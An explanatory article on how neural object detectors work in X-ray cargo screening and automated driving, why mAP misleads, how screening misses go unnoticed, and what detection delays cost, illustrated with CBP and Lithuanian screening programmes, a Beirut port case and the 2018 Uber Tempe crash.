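# Adversarial attacks on neural networks that screen cargo and steer cars

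## How does a neural network find a dangerous object in a cargo scan or on a road?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to its input that causes the network to make a mistake, although a person would still judge the changed input correctly. Such attacks matter for public safety in X-ray screening, where networks mark suspected weapons, explosives or contraband in bags, parcels and freight containers, and in automated driving, where they find signs, vehicles and people around the car. Both fields rely heavily on object detectors, programs that take an image and return a list of boxes, each with a class label ("knife", "pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Failing to report a real object is called a miss, and reporting an object that is not there is called a false alarm.

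### From image to list

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Many detectors process it with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the grid. At each position the filter multiplies the pixel values under it by its own numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, write this for a single-channel image as

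Y(i,j) = Σᵤ Σᵥ X(i+u, j+v) · W(u,v) + b

where X is the image, W the filter, b a constant and Y the resulting map, which has large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Nobody designs these filters by hand. Developers feed the network thousands of images in which people have already drawn and labelled the boxes, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. After training, filters in the early layers respond to edges, and filters in later layers respond to shapes that look more like whole objects.

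The network uses its last feature maps to compute candidate boxes, far more than there are objects. According to *TrackFlood* (2026), recent detectors in the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family evaluate about 8,400 candidate positions in an image of 640 by 640 pixels. YOLO models are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes together. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN take longer because they first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region.

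Every candidate has a position, a size and a score for each class. A candidate over the outline of a pistol might score 0.91 for "gun", 0.04 for "knife" and 0.02 for "scissors", and the software would then label it "gun, 0.91". Ordinary training does not guarantee that 91 of every 100 candidates with that label are guns, even though the score looks like a probability.

The people who deploy the detector choose a confidence threshold, and the software then discards every candidate box that scores below it. The remaining boxes usually include duplicates, since one truck can produce a dozen boxes in nearly the same place. Most detectors remove these with non-maximum suppression, in which the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

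The software measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not touch have an IoU of 0. If two squares of 10 by 10 units are offset sideways by 2 units, they share 80 square units and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. An offset of 5 units lowers it to 0.33. In a tightly packed suitcase, the procedure can cause a miss, because the boxes around two knives lying side by side may overlap enough for the software to delete one as a duplicate. Some newer models avoid this step. The one that *YOLO26* (2026) analyses learns during training to output a single box per object.

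### What the threshold trades

Suppose a batch of scans contains five knives, and a detector outputs eight boxes labeled "knife" after removing duplicates. The scores below are invented.

| Score | What the box contains | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | knife | found | found | found |
| 0.88 | knife | found | found | found |
| 0.74 | umbrella rib | – | false alarm | false alarm |
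| 0.66 | knife | missed | found | found |
| 0.52 | knife | missed | found | found |
| 0.41 | hinge | – | – | false alarm |
| 0.33 | knife | missed | missed | found |
| 0.21 | cable | – | – | false alarm |
| | **Misses / false alarms** | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| | **Precision / recall** | 100% / 40% | 80% / 80% | 63% / 100% |

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, which is what most people mean by a detection rate. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.20 finds all five knives but leads to three needless searches. No threshold in the table gives both perfect precision and perfect recall, so the choice depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. An attacker may need to lower an object's score only slightly to hide it. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector stops reporting the knife with a score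 of 0.52 if that score drops by 0.03.

### Why mAP is not a detection rate

Research papers mostly summarise a detector in a single figure, mean average precision (mAP), and many papers on attacks report their results as a fall in it. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, set out how evaluators compute it. They match each predicted box to a box that a person drew, usually on the condition that the IoU exceeds 0.50, and they allow each real object only one match. Then they move the threshold through its whole range and record precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision (AP) for that class:

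AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

where Rₙ and Pₙ are recall and precision at step n. For the invented knives, recall rises by 0.2 with each knife, at precisions of 1, 1, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.71, which gives an AP of 0.85. The mean over all classes is the mAP, and it often appears on a scale of 0 to 100. The stricter variant mAP50:95 repeats the calculation for ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages them.

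AP depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If an attack halved every score in the table, the order would not change and AP would stay at 0.85. But the highest-scoring knife would drop to 0.475, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 would report nothing, and recall would fall from 80 per cent to zero.

AP can also change when a detector finds the same objects. *Beyond mAP* (2022) gives the example of a detector that makes ten predictions for ten objects, one of them false. The detector finds the same nine objects in both cases, but AP is 0.90 if the false box has the lowest score and 0.81 if it has the highest.

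Because mAP is an average over classes, it can hide a failure on one of them. In a detector with twelve classes, a fall in average precision from 90 to 0 on guns would lower mAP by only 7.5 points. mAP50:95 also falls when the boxes become looser, even if the detector still finds every object. A drop in mAP from 80 to 40 under attack therefore does not mean that the detector misses half of the objects. *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019) notes that a detector in use needs one fixed threshold, and that mAP may misrepresent its accuracy there. For a screening post or a car, recall and false alarms at the working threshold are more useful measures.

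### How an X-ray image arises

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through an object and measures how much of it comes out on the far side. The intensity falls exponentially:

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity of the entering beam, x is the thickness of the material, and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which depends on the material and the energy of the beam. About 37 per cent of the beam gets through if μx equals 1, and about 14 per cent if it equals 2.

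When two objects lie in the path of the beam, their exponents add, as in the equations in *Material Decomposed Cargo Imaging with Dual Energy Megavoltage Radiography* (Shikhaliev, 2017). An object with μx = 1 and another with μx = 2 together let through exp(−3), or 5 per cent, of the beam, whichever comes first. Both objects contribute to the same pixel in a scan, whereas in a photograph the nearer one covers the farther one. A knife under a laptop therefore appears in a scan as a slightly darker shape within a dark one.

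A single reading cannot separate material from thickness, because a thin sheet of steel and a thick block of plastic may give the same grey. Many scanners therefore take two images at different beam energies. Software uses the difference to estimate the material's effective atomic number and assigns it a colour (Akcay and Breckon, 2020, *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*). Baggage scans commonly show organic matter in orange and metal in blue. Ordinary paint, which can change a camera image completely, barely shows up in such a scan.

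Computed tomography builds a three-dimensional image from many views, but it is slower and the equipment costs more. According to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025), the great majority of scanners in use still produce flat, single-view images, and human operators still do most of the inspection.

### Bags and containers

Dangerous objects are much harder to find in freight containers than in bags. The table is based on the comparison by Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016), with beam energies from *A Curve-based Material Recognition Method in MeV Dual-energy X-ray Imaging System* (2014).

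| | Hand luggage | 40-foot container |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.063 m³ | 67.6 m³ |
| Walls | usually fabric or plastic | steel |
| Beam energy | usually below 1 MeV | a few MeV |
| Clutter | little | heavy |
| Material information | usable | weak and noisy |
| A handgun in the image | large | very small |

The attenuation law determines the beam energy, in mega-electronvolts (MeV), that a cargo scanner needs. *X-Radiography of Cargo Containers* (Katz, Blanpied and colleagues, 2007) considers a typical load with an average density of 0.3 grams per cubic centimetre, which puts 78 grams of matter in the path of each square centimetre of beam. At energies below a few hundred thousand electronvolts, only about 1.7 ten-millionths of the beam would get through, too little for an image. At several MeV, about 14 per cent gets through.

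The stronger beam makes materials harder to tell apart, because attenuation at these energies changes little from one energy to the next. Rogers and colleagues cite a prototype cargo scanner that confused water with aluminium in up to 40 per cent of cases, even at the thickness where it performed best. The colour code that helps a baggage detector is therefore much less reliable for cargo.

Shrinking a large scan also makes small objects harder to detect. Shikhaliev's simulated scanner records one column of pixels for every 3 millimetres of cargo, so a 12-metre container spans 4,000 columns and a 20-centimetre handgun about 67. If the software shrank the whole image to 640 pixels across, the gun would be about 11 pixels long. Developers can preserve detail by cutting the scan into tiles and running the network on each one, but this also gives the network many more harmless patches that could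 trigger false alarms.

Most of the public image collections that Cani and colleagues list show baggage. Rogers and colleagues attribute the shortage of cargo research largely to commercial and security secrecy and to academics' difficulty getting access to scanners. Results from bags are therefore indirect evidence about containers, and a detector that does well on one may do badly on the other.

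### The detector inside a car

In a car, the detector is one part of a longer software pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical arrangement, which starts with the sensors. Cameras supply colour and texture, including the text on signs. LiDAR measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures distance with radio waves, and also measures speed. The perception software uses these data to detect and classify objects, and a tracker links each object's boxes across successive frames to follow its position and velocity. A prediction module estimates where each road user will be over the next several seconds. The planner then computes a path and a speed, and the controller turns them into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

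Detection, planning and control run at different rates. For a small drone, Gammelli and colleagues give about 30 detections, 10 updates of the planned path and 200 flight-controller corrections a second. A car at 50 km/h with a 30-frame-a-second camera moves 46 centimetres between images. Its tracker can keep following a pedestrian whom the detector misses for a frame or two, so an error in a single image may never affect the braking. If the detector misses the pedestrian for a full second, the error lasts 30 frames and the car travels almost 14 metres. An attack can therefore fool the network without changing what the car does, and a change in the car's behaviour is harder to show.

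Detection scores are also an imperfect measure of how well a car drives. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that perception modules may optimise metrics only weakly related to planning. Missing a car behind a fence can lower mAP as much as missing one in the lane ahead.

Whether a person is ready to correct an error depends on the car's level of automation. The engineering body SAE International uses a scale from 0, where the human does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. A Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car handles both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions and may ask the driver to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within the area and conditions its makers designed it for.

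Nebot and Berrio Perez use the informal label "L2++" for systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive an entire trip while the driver monitors it and remains responsible. Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4 within a limited service area and combine cameras, LiDAR and radar. Tesla's robotaxi pilot, which began in Austin in June 2025, used only cameras and initially had a safety driver in the passenger seat. An attentive supervisor can brake for a pedestrian the detector missed. In a driverless car, another sensor, another part of the software or, in some cases, a remote operator who notices in time has to correct the error.

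*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the classical chain still dominates in deployed vehicles, though Nebot and Berrio Perez see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy. An end-to-end model combines the chain's steps into one system that learns as a whole to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and acceleration, sometimes without producing a list of boxes. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) contrasts both approaches with vision-language-action models, which add language to an end-to-end system so that people can instruct it in words and it can draw on general knowledge when it selects an action.

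## What does a missed threat cost in cargo screening?

The harm from a missed threat depends on what the shipment contains. A missed bomb can destroy an aircraft, and missed drugs reach their buyers. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025. According to Medill on the Hill's coverage of a January 2026 congressional hearing, those scans led officers to 110,000 pounds (about 50 tonnes) of narcotics.

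A single lorry can carry hundreds of kilograms of drugs. *Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, gives figures for CBP's new drive-through scanners from May 2024 to May 2025. The scanners for commercial vehicles contributed to 34 seizures that included more than 9,400 kilograms of drugs, an average of about 276 kilograms per seizure. The scanners for passenger vehicles contributed to 48 seizures with more than 1,100 kilograms, or about 23 kilograms each.

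### Attackers already hide things from screeners

In October 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen sent two bombs towards the United States as air freight, with the explosive inside printer cartridges. Qatar Airways, which had carried one of them on passenger flights, said that X-ray screening and sniffer dogs could not have detected it. Officials found the parcels in Dubai and at East Midlands Airport in England because Saudi intelligence had warned them. British police did not find the explosive when they first searched the East Midlands parcel.

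In July 2024, parcels sent from Vilnius caught fire at a DHL hub in Leipzig, in a lorry in Poland and at a DHL warehouse in Birmingham. A fourth parcel failed to ignite. The senders had hidden incendiary devices among consumer goods, including massage cushions. In October, the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service told parliament that the Leipzig parcel would have caused a crash if it had ignited in flight. In September 2025, Lithuania's Prosecutor General's Office announced a terrorism case against fifteen suspects and linked the plot to Russian military intelligence. Russia has denied involvement.

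In both plots, the senders relied on the contents looking harmless to the people or machines that checked them, and neither plot involved fooling a neural network. Drug traffickers also rely on their shipments looking harmless, and the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) cites reports that they may be adapting their packaging to basic X-ray methods. If inspectors start using a neural network, people who already design shipments to get past the scanner have a reason to design them to get past the network too. Researchers have tried this in the laboratory with an attack called X-Adv.

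### How much cargo passes through a scanner

In fiscal year 2024, about 13.0 million commercial vehicles and 98.4 million passenger vehicles entered the United States by land. *Border Security* (Benedict, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that CBP scanned 27 per cent of commercial vehicles that year, up from 16 per cent in 2020, and 8 per cent of passenger vehicles, up from 2 per cent. According to GAO's audit, these percentages are for the border with Mexico. The Congressional Research Service gives lower figures for 2024, 15 per cent of lorries and 1 per cent of passenger vehicles, but does not limit them to one border, which may explain part of the gap. It also reports scanning rates of 2 per cent for sea containers and 98 per cent for rail cars.

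Scanning rates have risen since. FedScoop's *CBP advancing use of scanning tech as ICE pulls some staffers away* reports that Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, gave rates of 37 per cent for commercial vehicles and 13 per cent for passenger vehicles at the January 2026 hearing. Most vehicles still cross without a scan, so no image network can find anything in them. A 2021 law required CBP to draw up a plan for scanning all vehicles by 2027, but GAO found that the plan left out nine passenger crossings with 38 per cent of the passenger traffic on the southwest border.

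Much of the increase comes from scanners that CBP has installed since 2020 ahead of the booth where an officer interviews the driver. Before then, it kept scanners mainly for secondary inspection, where officers take vehicles that have already aroused suspicion. At the new scanners, a vehicle drives through and the image goes to a command centre, where officers look for anomalies and send their finding to the booth. At Calexico in California, an officer spotted anomalies in a car in a lane for pre-approved travellers, and a search turned up about 200 pounds of methamphetamine.

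Each new portal needs people to run it and read its images. Officials at all four regional offices that had such portals told GAO they did not always have enough staff to use them fully. At one crossing, some of the scanners for commercial vehicles stood idle during GAO's visit.

### What the networks do today

For several years, CBP has wanted software to do part of the image review. Its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, argued in testimony to Congress that having staff review every scan would either slow trade dramatically or require a massive increase in hiring (DHS, 2023). The department planned a "comprehensive first-line review" using anomaly-detection models, which mark parts of a scan that look unusual for that kind of vehicle or load. CBP awarded three development contracts in 2023 and a fourth for independent review. According to FedScoop, it also planned to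 offer companies around one million images of lorries and cars for a pilot project, in which one proposed task was to tell whether a trailer was empty.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2025 that CBP had not yet implemented the algorithms. At the January 2026 hearing, Sabatino said AI was helping to automate image analysis, but she also described the algorithms on the southwest border as "in training" and said she hoped they would free up staff in future. Her remarks suggest that CBP was testing the algorithms more than relying on them.

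In April 2026, CBP again asked companies what they could offer, in a *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) that does not commit it to buying anything. It asked about software that finds anomalies, contraband and altered vehicles, and that checks whether a load matches its paperwork. It wanted components for its existing computer systems, along with performance figures. Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes of border scans* (2026) reports that CBP's scanners produce tens of thousands of images a day, a volume that the agency said "can be overwhelming for human operators".

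Under the request, the network advises an officer, who makes the decision. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CBP is interested in tools that highlight areas of an image and give each vehicle a risk score to support the officer's review. In May 2026, a CBP executive said the agency was already embedding models in its scanners to flag suspected contraband for officers, according to MeriTalk's *CBP Expands AI, Biometric Technology Ahead of FIFA World Cup, Olympics*. She did not say how many crossings this covered.

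Lithuania's customs service receives around 1,000 X-ray images of lorries and railway wagons a day when all border posts are open. A train may have about 60 wagons, and analysts have up to 30 minutes to assess it, or about 30 seconds a wagon. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, describes DIRVA, the system that customs and the software company Novian built for this work. It took about two years to develop and cost around 2.2 million euros.

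When a scan arrives, DIRVA first checks whether the image is good enough to use. It identifies the type of vehicle, choosing among nine categories of railway wagon as well as road vehicles, and selects the algorithm for that type. It then reads the wagon number and matches it to the customs declaration. Finally, it searches the image for suspicious objects, draws a box around any it finds and gives the vehicle a risk score as a percentage. Vehicles with higher scores go to the top of the analysts' list.

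DIRVA ranks wagons and advises an analyst, who always decides whether to order a physical inspection. But if an altered load gave a wagon a low score, the wagon would move down the list, and an analyst with half a minute per wagon might only glance at it.

### An early test on containers

In *Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning*, Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues (2016) presented what they called the first use of convolutional networks to find "small metallic threats" in full-size container scans. They chose the vague term so that malicious readers could not easily find the paper by keyword, and said only that the objects are similar in shape to hand drills. Such an object may fill 0.1 per cent of the image.

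Scans of real smuggled weapons are rare, so the researchers made their own examples by inserting about 700 separate threat images into scans of ordinary rail freight. They combined the images by multiplying their brightness values, in line with the attenuation law. They put threats into half of the 100,000 freight scans and kept a quarter of the set for testing. No threat image or freight scan appeared in both training and testing.

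The program scored many overlapping windows of 256 by 256 pixels and gave each container the highest score among its windows. It classified each image as a whole rather than drawing labelled boxes around objects, as a detector does. The researchers set the threshold so that the program found 90 per cent of the threats. At that threshold, the best network also flagged 6 per cent of harmless containers.

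The comparison methods raised far more false alarms at the same detection rate. The better of two older methods with hand-designed features flagged 72 per cent of harmless containers, and networks that had learned from ordinary photographs flagged about 85 per cent. For one network, replacing the raw brightness values with their logarithms cut false alarms from 47 to 9 per cent. This is probably because X-rays weaken exponentially as they pass through material, so on a logarithmic scale the effects of overlapping objects add up, and an object darkens the image by about the same amount whatever lies behind it.

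These results are for synthetic images from one type of scanner, and about a fifth of the scans showed empty containers, which are easier to clear than full ones. The scanner manufacturer Rapiscan helped fund the work and employed one of the researchers. Jaccard and colleagues wrote that the method needed tests on real concealed threats before field use, and they did not test it against someone trying to evade it. Their figures are ten years old and do not describe the systems at CBP or in Lithuania, but they are specific enough to use in a calculation.

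### Why a fall in detection would go unnoticed

Suppose 10,000 containers pass through a scanner and one of them hides a threat. A network that detects 90 per cent of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent will probably find the threat, but it will also raise about 600 false alarms on the other 9,999 containers. If an attack lowers the detection rate to 30 per cent without changing the false-alarm rate, the network will probably miss the threat and still raise about 600 false alarms.

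| For 10,000 containers with one threat | 90% detection | 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms | 599.9 | 599.9 |
| Expected finds | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected alarms in total | 600.8 | 600.2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 668 | 1 in 2,001 |
| Chance that a cleared container holds the threat | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 13,400 |

The network now misses two thirds of the threats it used to find, but the alarm count falls by an average of only 0.6 per batch of 10,000 containers. If each container's result is independent, chance alone moves the number of false alarms by about 24 either way from one batch to the next, so nobody watching the daily count could see the difference. Clearance by the network is now almost worthless, because the chance that a container holds the threat was 1 in 10,000 before the scan and is still 1 in 13,400 after clearance.

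The number of seizures is a better indicator, but it responds slowly. Over 100,000 containers with ten threats, the expected finds would fall from nine to three. An operator would need to know the total number of threats to recognize that screening had got worse, but nobody knows it, and the Congressional Research Service points out that no comprehensive data exist on the drugs that get through. The drop could equally mean that fewer smugglers had tried.

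Routine tests may not reveal the problem either. An attacker who alters only his own shipment does not change how the network responds to other cargo, so the network would still find nine out of ten ordinary test weapons. Officers can look for such failures by opening some containers at random, regardless of their scores.

None of the three key performance parameters that CBP set for its scanning programme in 2015 measures the share of hidden threats that the scanners or their operators find. The first is the share of time that the scanners are available, which averaged 90 per cent in 2024 against a target of 95. The other two concern the inspection of high-risk vehicles and of targeted cargo, but GAO found that CBP had not clearly defined either and had reported no results for them.

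A system that learns from its own inspections can have a similar blind spot. Lithuanian customs records the result of each physical inspection in DIRVA and can use these records to train the models further. If analysts mostly open the wagons that DIRVA ranks highly, the records will contain many of its false alarms but few of its misses, so there will be little data for correcting the misses.

### The price of a false alarm

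A false alarm wastes time and sometimes damages property. CBP officers may first use dogs, handheld X-ray devices or small cameras to narrow down the location of the suspected item. If they are still suspicious, they may unload the vehicle, take parts of it apart or drill into it. GAO describes such manual inspection as more costly and time-consuming than a scan, and scanning is meant to avoid it where possible.

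A false alarm rate of 6 per cent is very high at border scale. If CBP had used a network like the one from 2016 to scan all 13.0 million commercial vehicles that entered by land in 2024, it would have had about 780,000 false alarms, or more than 2,100 a day. Officers referred just over 15,000 commercial vehicles for further inspection that year based on scans taken ahead of the booths. At the same rate of false alarms, Lithuania's 1,000 daily images would produce about 60 a day.

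Human reviewers also send many vehicles to inspection for each seizure. The 15,000 commercial referrals led to 34 seizures, about one in 440, and almost 28,000 passenger vehicle referrals led to 48, about one in 580. These ratios are rough, because the referrals cover fiscal year 2024 and the seizures cover the twelve months from May 2024. But they are close to the 1 in 668 in the invented example, which suggests that its assumption of one threat in 10,000 containers is plausible.

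Operators can also reduce false alarms per find without raising the threshold, by scanning vehicles that are more likely to hold a threat. If intelligence and customs records narrowed the traffic to a group in which one container in 100 held a threat, the same network would produce 90 finds and 594 false alarms in 10,000 scans, and about 13 per cent of its alarms would be real. CBP already benefits from selection. According to its own scanning plan, which GAO cites, more than 90 per cent of drug seizures from 2017 to 2021 came from scanning about 2 per cent of passenger vehicles in secondary inspection.

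False alarms can also help an attacker. Someone who can make harmless shipments look suspicious could fill the inspection bays, and managers under pressure to keep traffic moving might raise the score that triggers an inspection. Real threats with middling scores would then be easier to miss.

### When officers rely on the network

In its April 2026 request, CBP repeatedly stresses the human in the loop. It describes the models as tools "to assist CBP employees with making better decisions faster" (quoted in CDO Magazine's *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools*, 2026). How much protection officers add depends on which images they still examine.

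Suppose officers always confirm a real threat that the network flags, and also find half of the threats in the images it clears. If the network detects 90 per cent of threats, the network and officers together find 95 per cent. If an attack cuts the network's rate to 30 per cent, together they still find 65 per cent, because the officers find half of the 70 per cent that the network misses. But if officers examine only flagged images, the same attack cuts the combined rate from 90 to 30 per cent.

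The economic case for these systems supports the second arrangement. DHS said in 2023 that a first-line review by models would let staff concentrate on riskier shipments, and Sabatino told Congress that AI reduces the time officers need for manual review. The network would save little work if officers kept studying every image as carefully as before, but the more time it saves them, the fewer chances they have to catch threats it misses.

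Officers who do look may also be too ready to agree with the machine. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that people's well-documented tendency to defer to automated outputs weakens the human in the loop as a safeguard. It was writing about DHS's use of AI in general and did not measure how cargo inspectors behave. The low base rate of threats suggests that officers are likely both to dismiss correct alarms and to trust wrong clearances. They have reason to dismiss an alarm after seeing hundreds of false ones in a row, and to trust a clearance if they have almost never seen a cleared container turn out badly.

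Human review without a network is also flawed. Jaccard and colleagues called visual inspection of container images "very slow and unreliable" because officers must look for tiny objects in heavy clutter and cannot learn what every harmless cargo looks like. Their best network took about 3.5 seconds per image. There is therefore a strong case for adding a network when nobody is trying to deceive it, provided that officers still check some of the images it clears.

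### Correct labels and a missed threat in Beirut

An inspection can fail even if the network identifies every item correctly. *What Beirut's Port Scanners Miss About Militant Supply Chains* (2026), by Karim Chebaklo, a board member of the Beirut Port Authority, describes such a case. The port recently replaced scanners from 2008 with a system that handles 60 to 100 containers an hour, compared with about 40 a day under manual inspection. Its software compares each X-ray image with the shipping documents and raises an alert if, for example, a load declared as plastic toys looks like heavy machinery.

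According to Chebaklo, the system clears a container when the scan and the paperwork match, which gives it a larger role than DIRVA has in Lithuania. Customs officials operate the scanners and the port authority monitors them, but he does not say how often anyone reviews a clearance.

One container carried lithium batteries. Another, which arrived days later on a different ship for a different company, carried small drone propellers. Both loads were declared on the paperwork, and the system recognised and cleared them. News outlets then reported that militias in Lebanon were importing components and assembling attack drones there. Chebaklo went back to the port's paper records and added up the fibre-optic cable that had come in each month. According to Lebanese customs data reported by the broadcaster Al Hurra, imports of optical fibre and cable rose 76 per cent, from 83,000 tons in 2023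 to 146,000 in 2024.

He argues that normal civilian demand could hardly explain such a jump in a collapsing economy. He infers this from totals and does not trace any particular shipment to a drone. He also has a stake in how the port's security looks and wants more investment in systems like this one. But his main point does not depend on who received the cable. The software compared one container at a time with one set of documents, and nobody had asked it to look for patterns across ships, companies and weeks.

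Chebaklo considers the objection that the real problem is political, since Hezbollah has long had influence in Lebanon's customs and security institutions. He replies that the new scanners make it harder for individual officials to let cargo through, and that smugglers have moved to tunnels, illegal border crossings and small unauthorised ports. If he is right, the scanners have deterred some smuggling through the port, but smugglers can still avoid detection there without deceiving the network, by splitting a purchase into legal, correctly labelled parts.

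## What happens when a self-driving car misreads the road?

A self-driving car has far less time to recover from an error than a cargo screening system, where officers can open a container hours or days after a scanner has missed something in it. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. Before then, its software must find the pedestrian, predict where she is going and apply the brakes.

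### Four kinds of error

Perception software can miss an object, misclassify it, misjudge its position or report an object that does not exist. The car's response depends on how its tracker and planner handle the error.

A tracker can compensate when the detector misses an object for a frame or two, but it drops the object if the gap lasts much longer. If the detector has never found the object, the planner treats that stretch of road as empty and the car keeps its speed.

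A misclassified object is still on the car's list of detected objects, so the car may avoid it anyway. Problems usually start in the prediction module, which uses the class to predict where the object will go. A vehicle will probably stay in its lane, a pedestrian may cross the road, and a rubbish bin will stay where it is. If the software mistakes a pedestrian at the kerb for a bin, the planner may not slow the car until she is in the lane. Misclassifying a sign can change the car's speed directly, for example if the software reads a limit of 30 as 80.

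Position errors make the car brake too late or too gently. Suppose a stopped lorry is 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, but the software places it 25 metres ahead. The planner sets a steady deceleration of 3.9 m/s², which would stop the car in 25 metres, so the car hits the lorry at about 22 km/h. Distance estimates usually improve as the car gets closer, so the error has to persist to do this much damage. A sideways error of a metre or two can matter as much, because the software can place an object that is in the car's lane in the next one.

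A phantom object can make the car brake or swerve on an empty road. Many trackers guard against this by waiting to act on an object until it has appeared in several frames. The wait also delays the response to real objects. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the car travels about 1.4 metres for every three frames it waits.

### How much a late detection costs

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with firm braking of 7 m/s², that distance is 13.8 metres. If the car starts braking at a shorter distance s from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2as). A car whose software first detects an obstacle at 10 metres therefore hits it at about 26 km/h, even if the brakes act at once.

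The car travels another 13.9 metres for every second it fails to detect an obstacle, which is slightly more than its braking distance. The table gives the speed at impact for obstacles that come into view at different distances. These speeds do not include the effect of delays in the computer and the brakes.

| Obstacle comes into view at | Detected at once | Detected 0.5 s later | Detected 1 s later |
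|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | car stops | car stops | car stops |
| 25 m | car stops | car stops | 22 km/h |
| 20 m | car stops | 11 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 15 m | car stops | 32 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | 44 km/h | 50 km/h |

A car that loses one second of detection can still stop within 30 metres, but if it has only 15 metres, the delay turns a safe stop into a crash at almost full speed. Higher speeds leave less room for error because braking distance grows with the square of speed, reaching 55 metres at 100 km/h.

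A few metres of braking can make a large difference to the person in front of the car. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, Waymo says the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h). Slowing by that much takes about 4 metres at 7 m/s². Two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

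### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with LiDAR, radar and cameras, and it was travelling at about 72 km/h. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

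| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
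| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

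The software then predicted her path from the class it had assigned her. It treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so whenever one of those labels lasted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

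The car had enough room to stop for much of this time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from her and needed about 29 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s². At 1.5 seconds, the software detected that she was partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her and needed about 27 metres to stop.

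Uber's software then held back the brakes for one second, as it did whenever avoiding a crash would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or a very abrupt increase in braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her that the pause had begun. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² at the start of the pause, it would have hit her at roughly 30 km/h.

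The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic.

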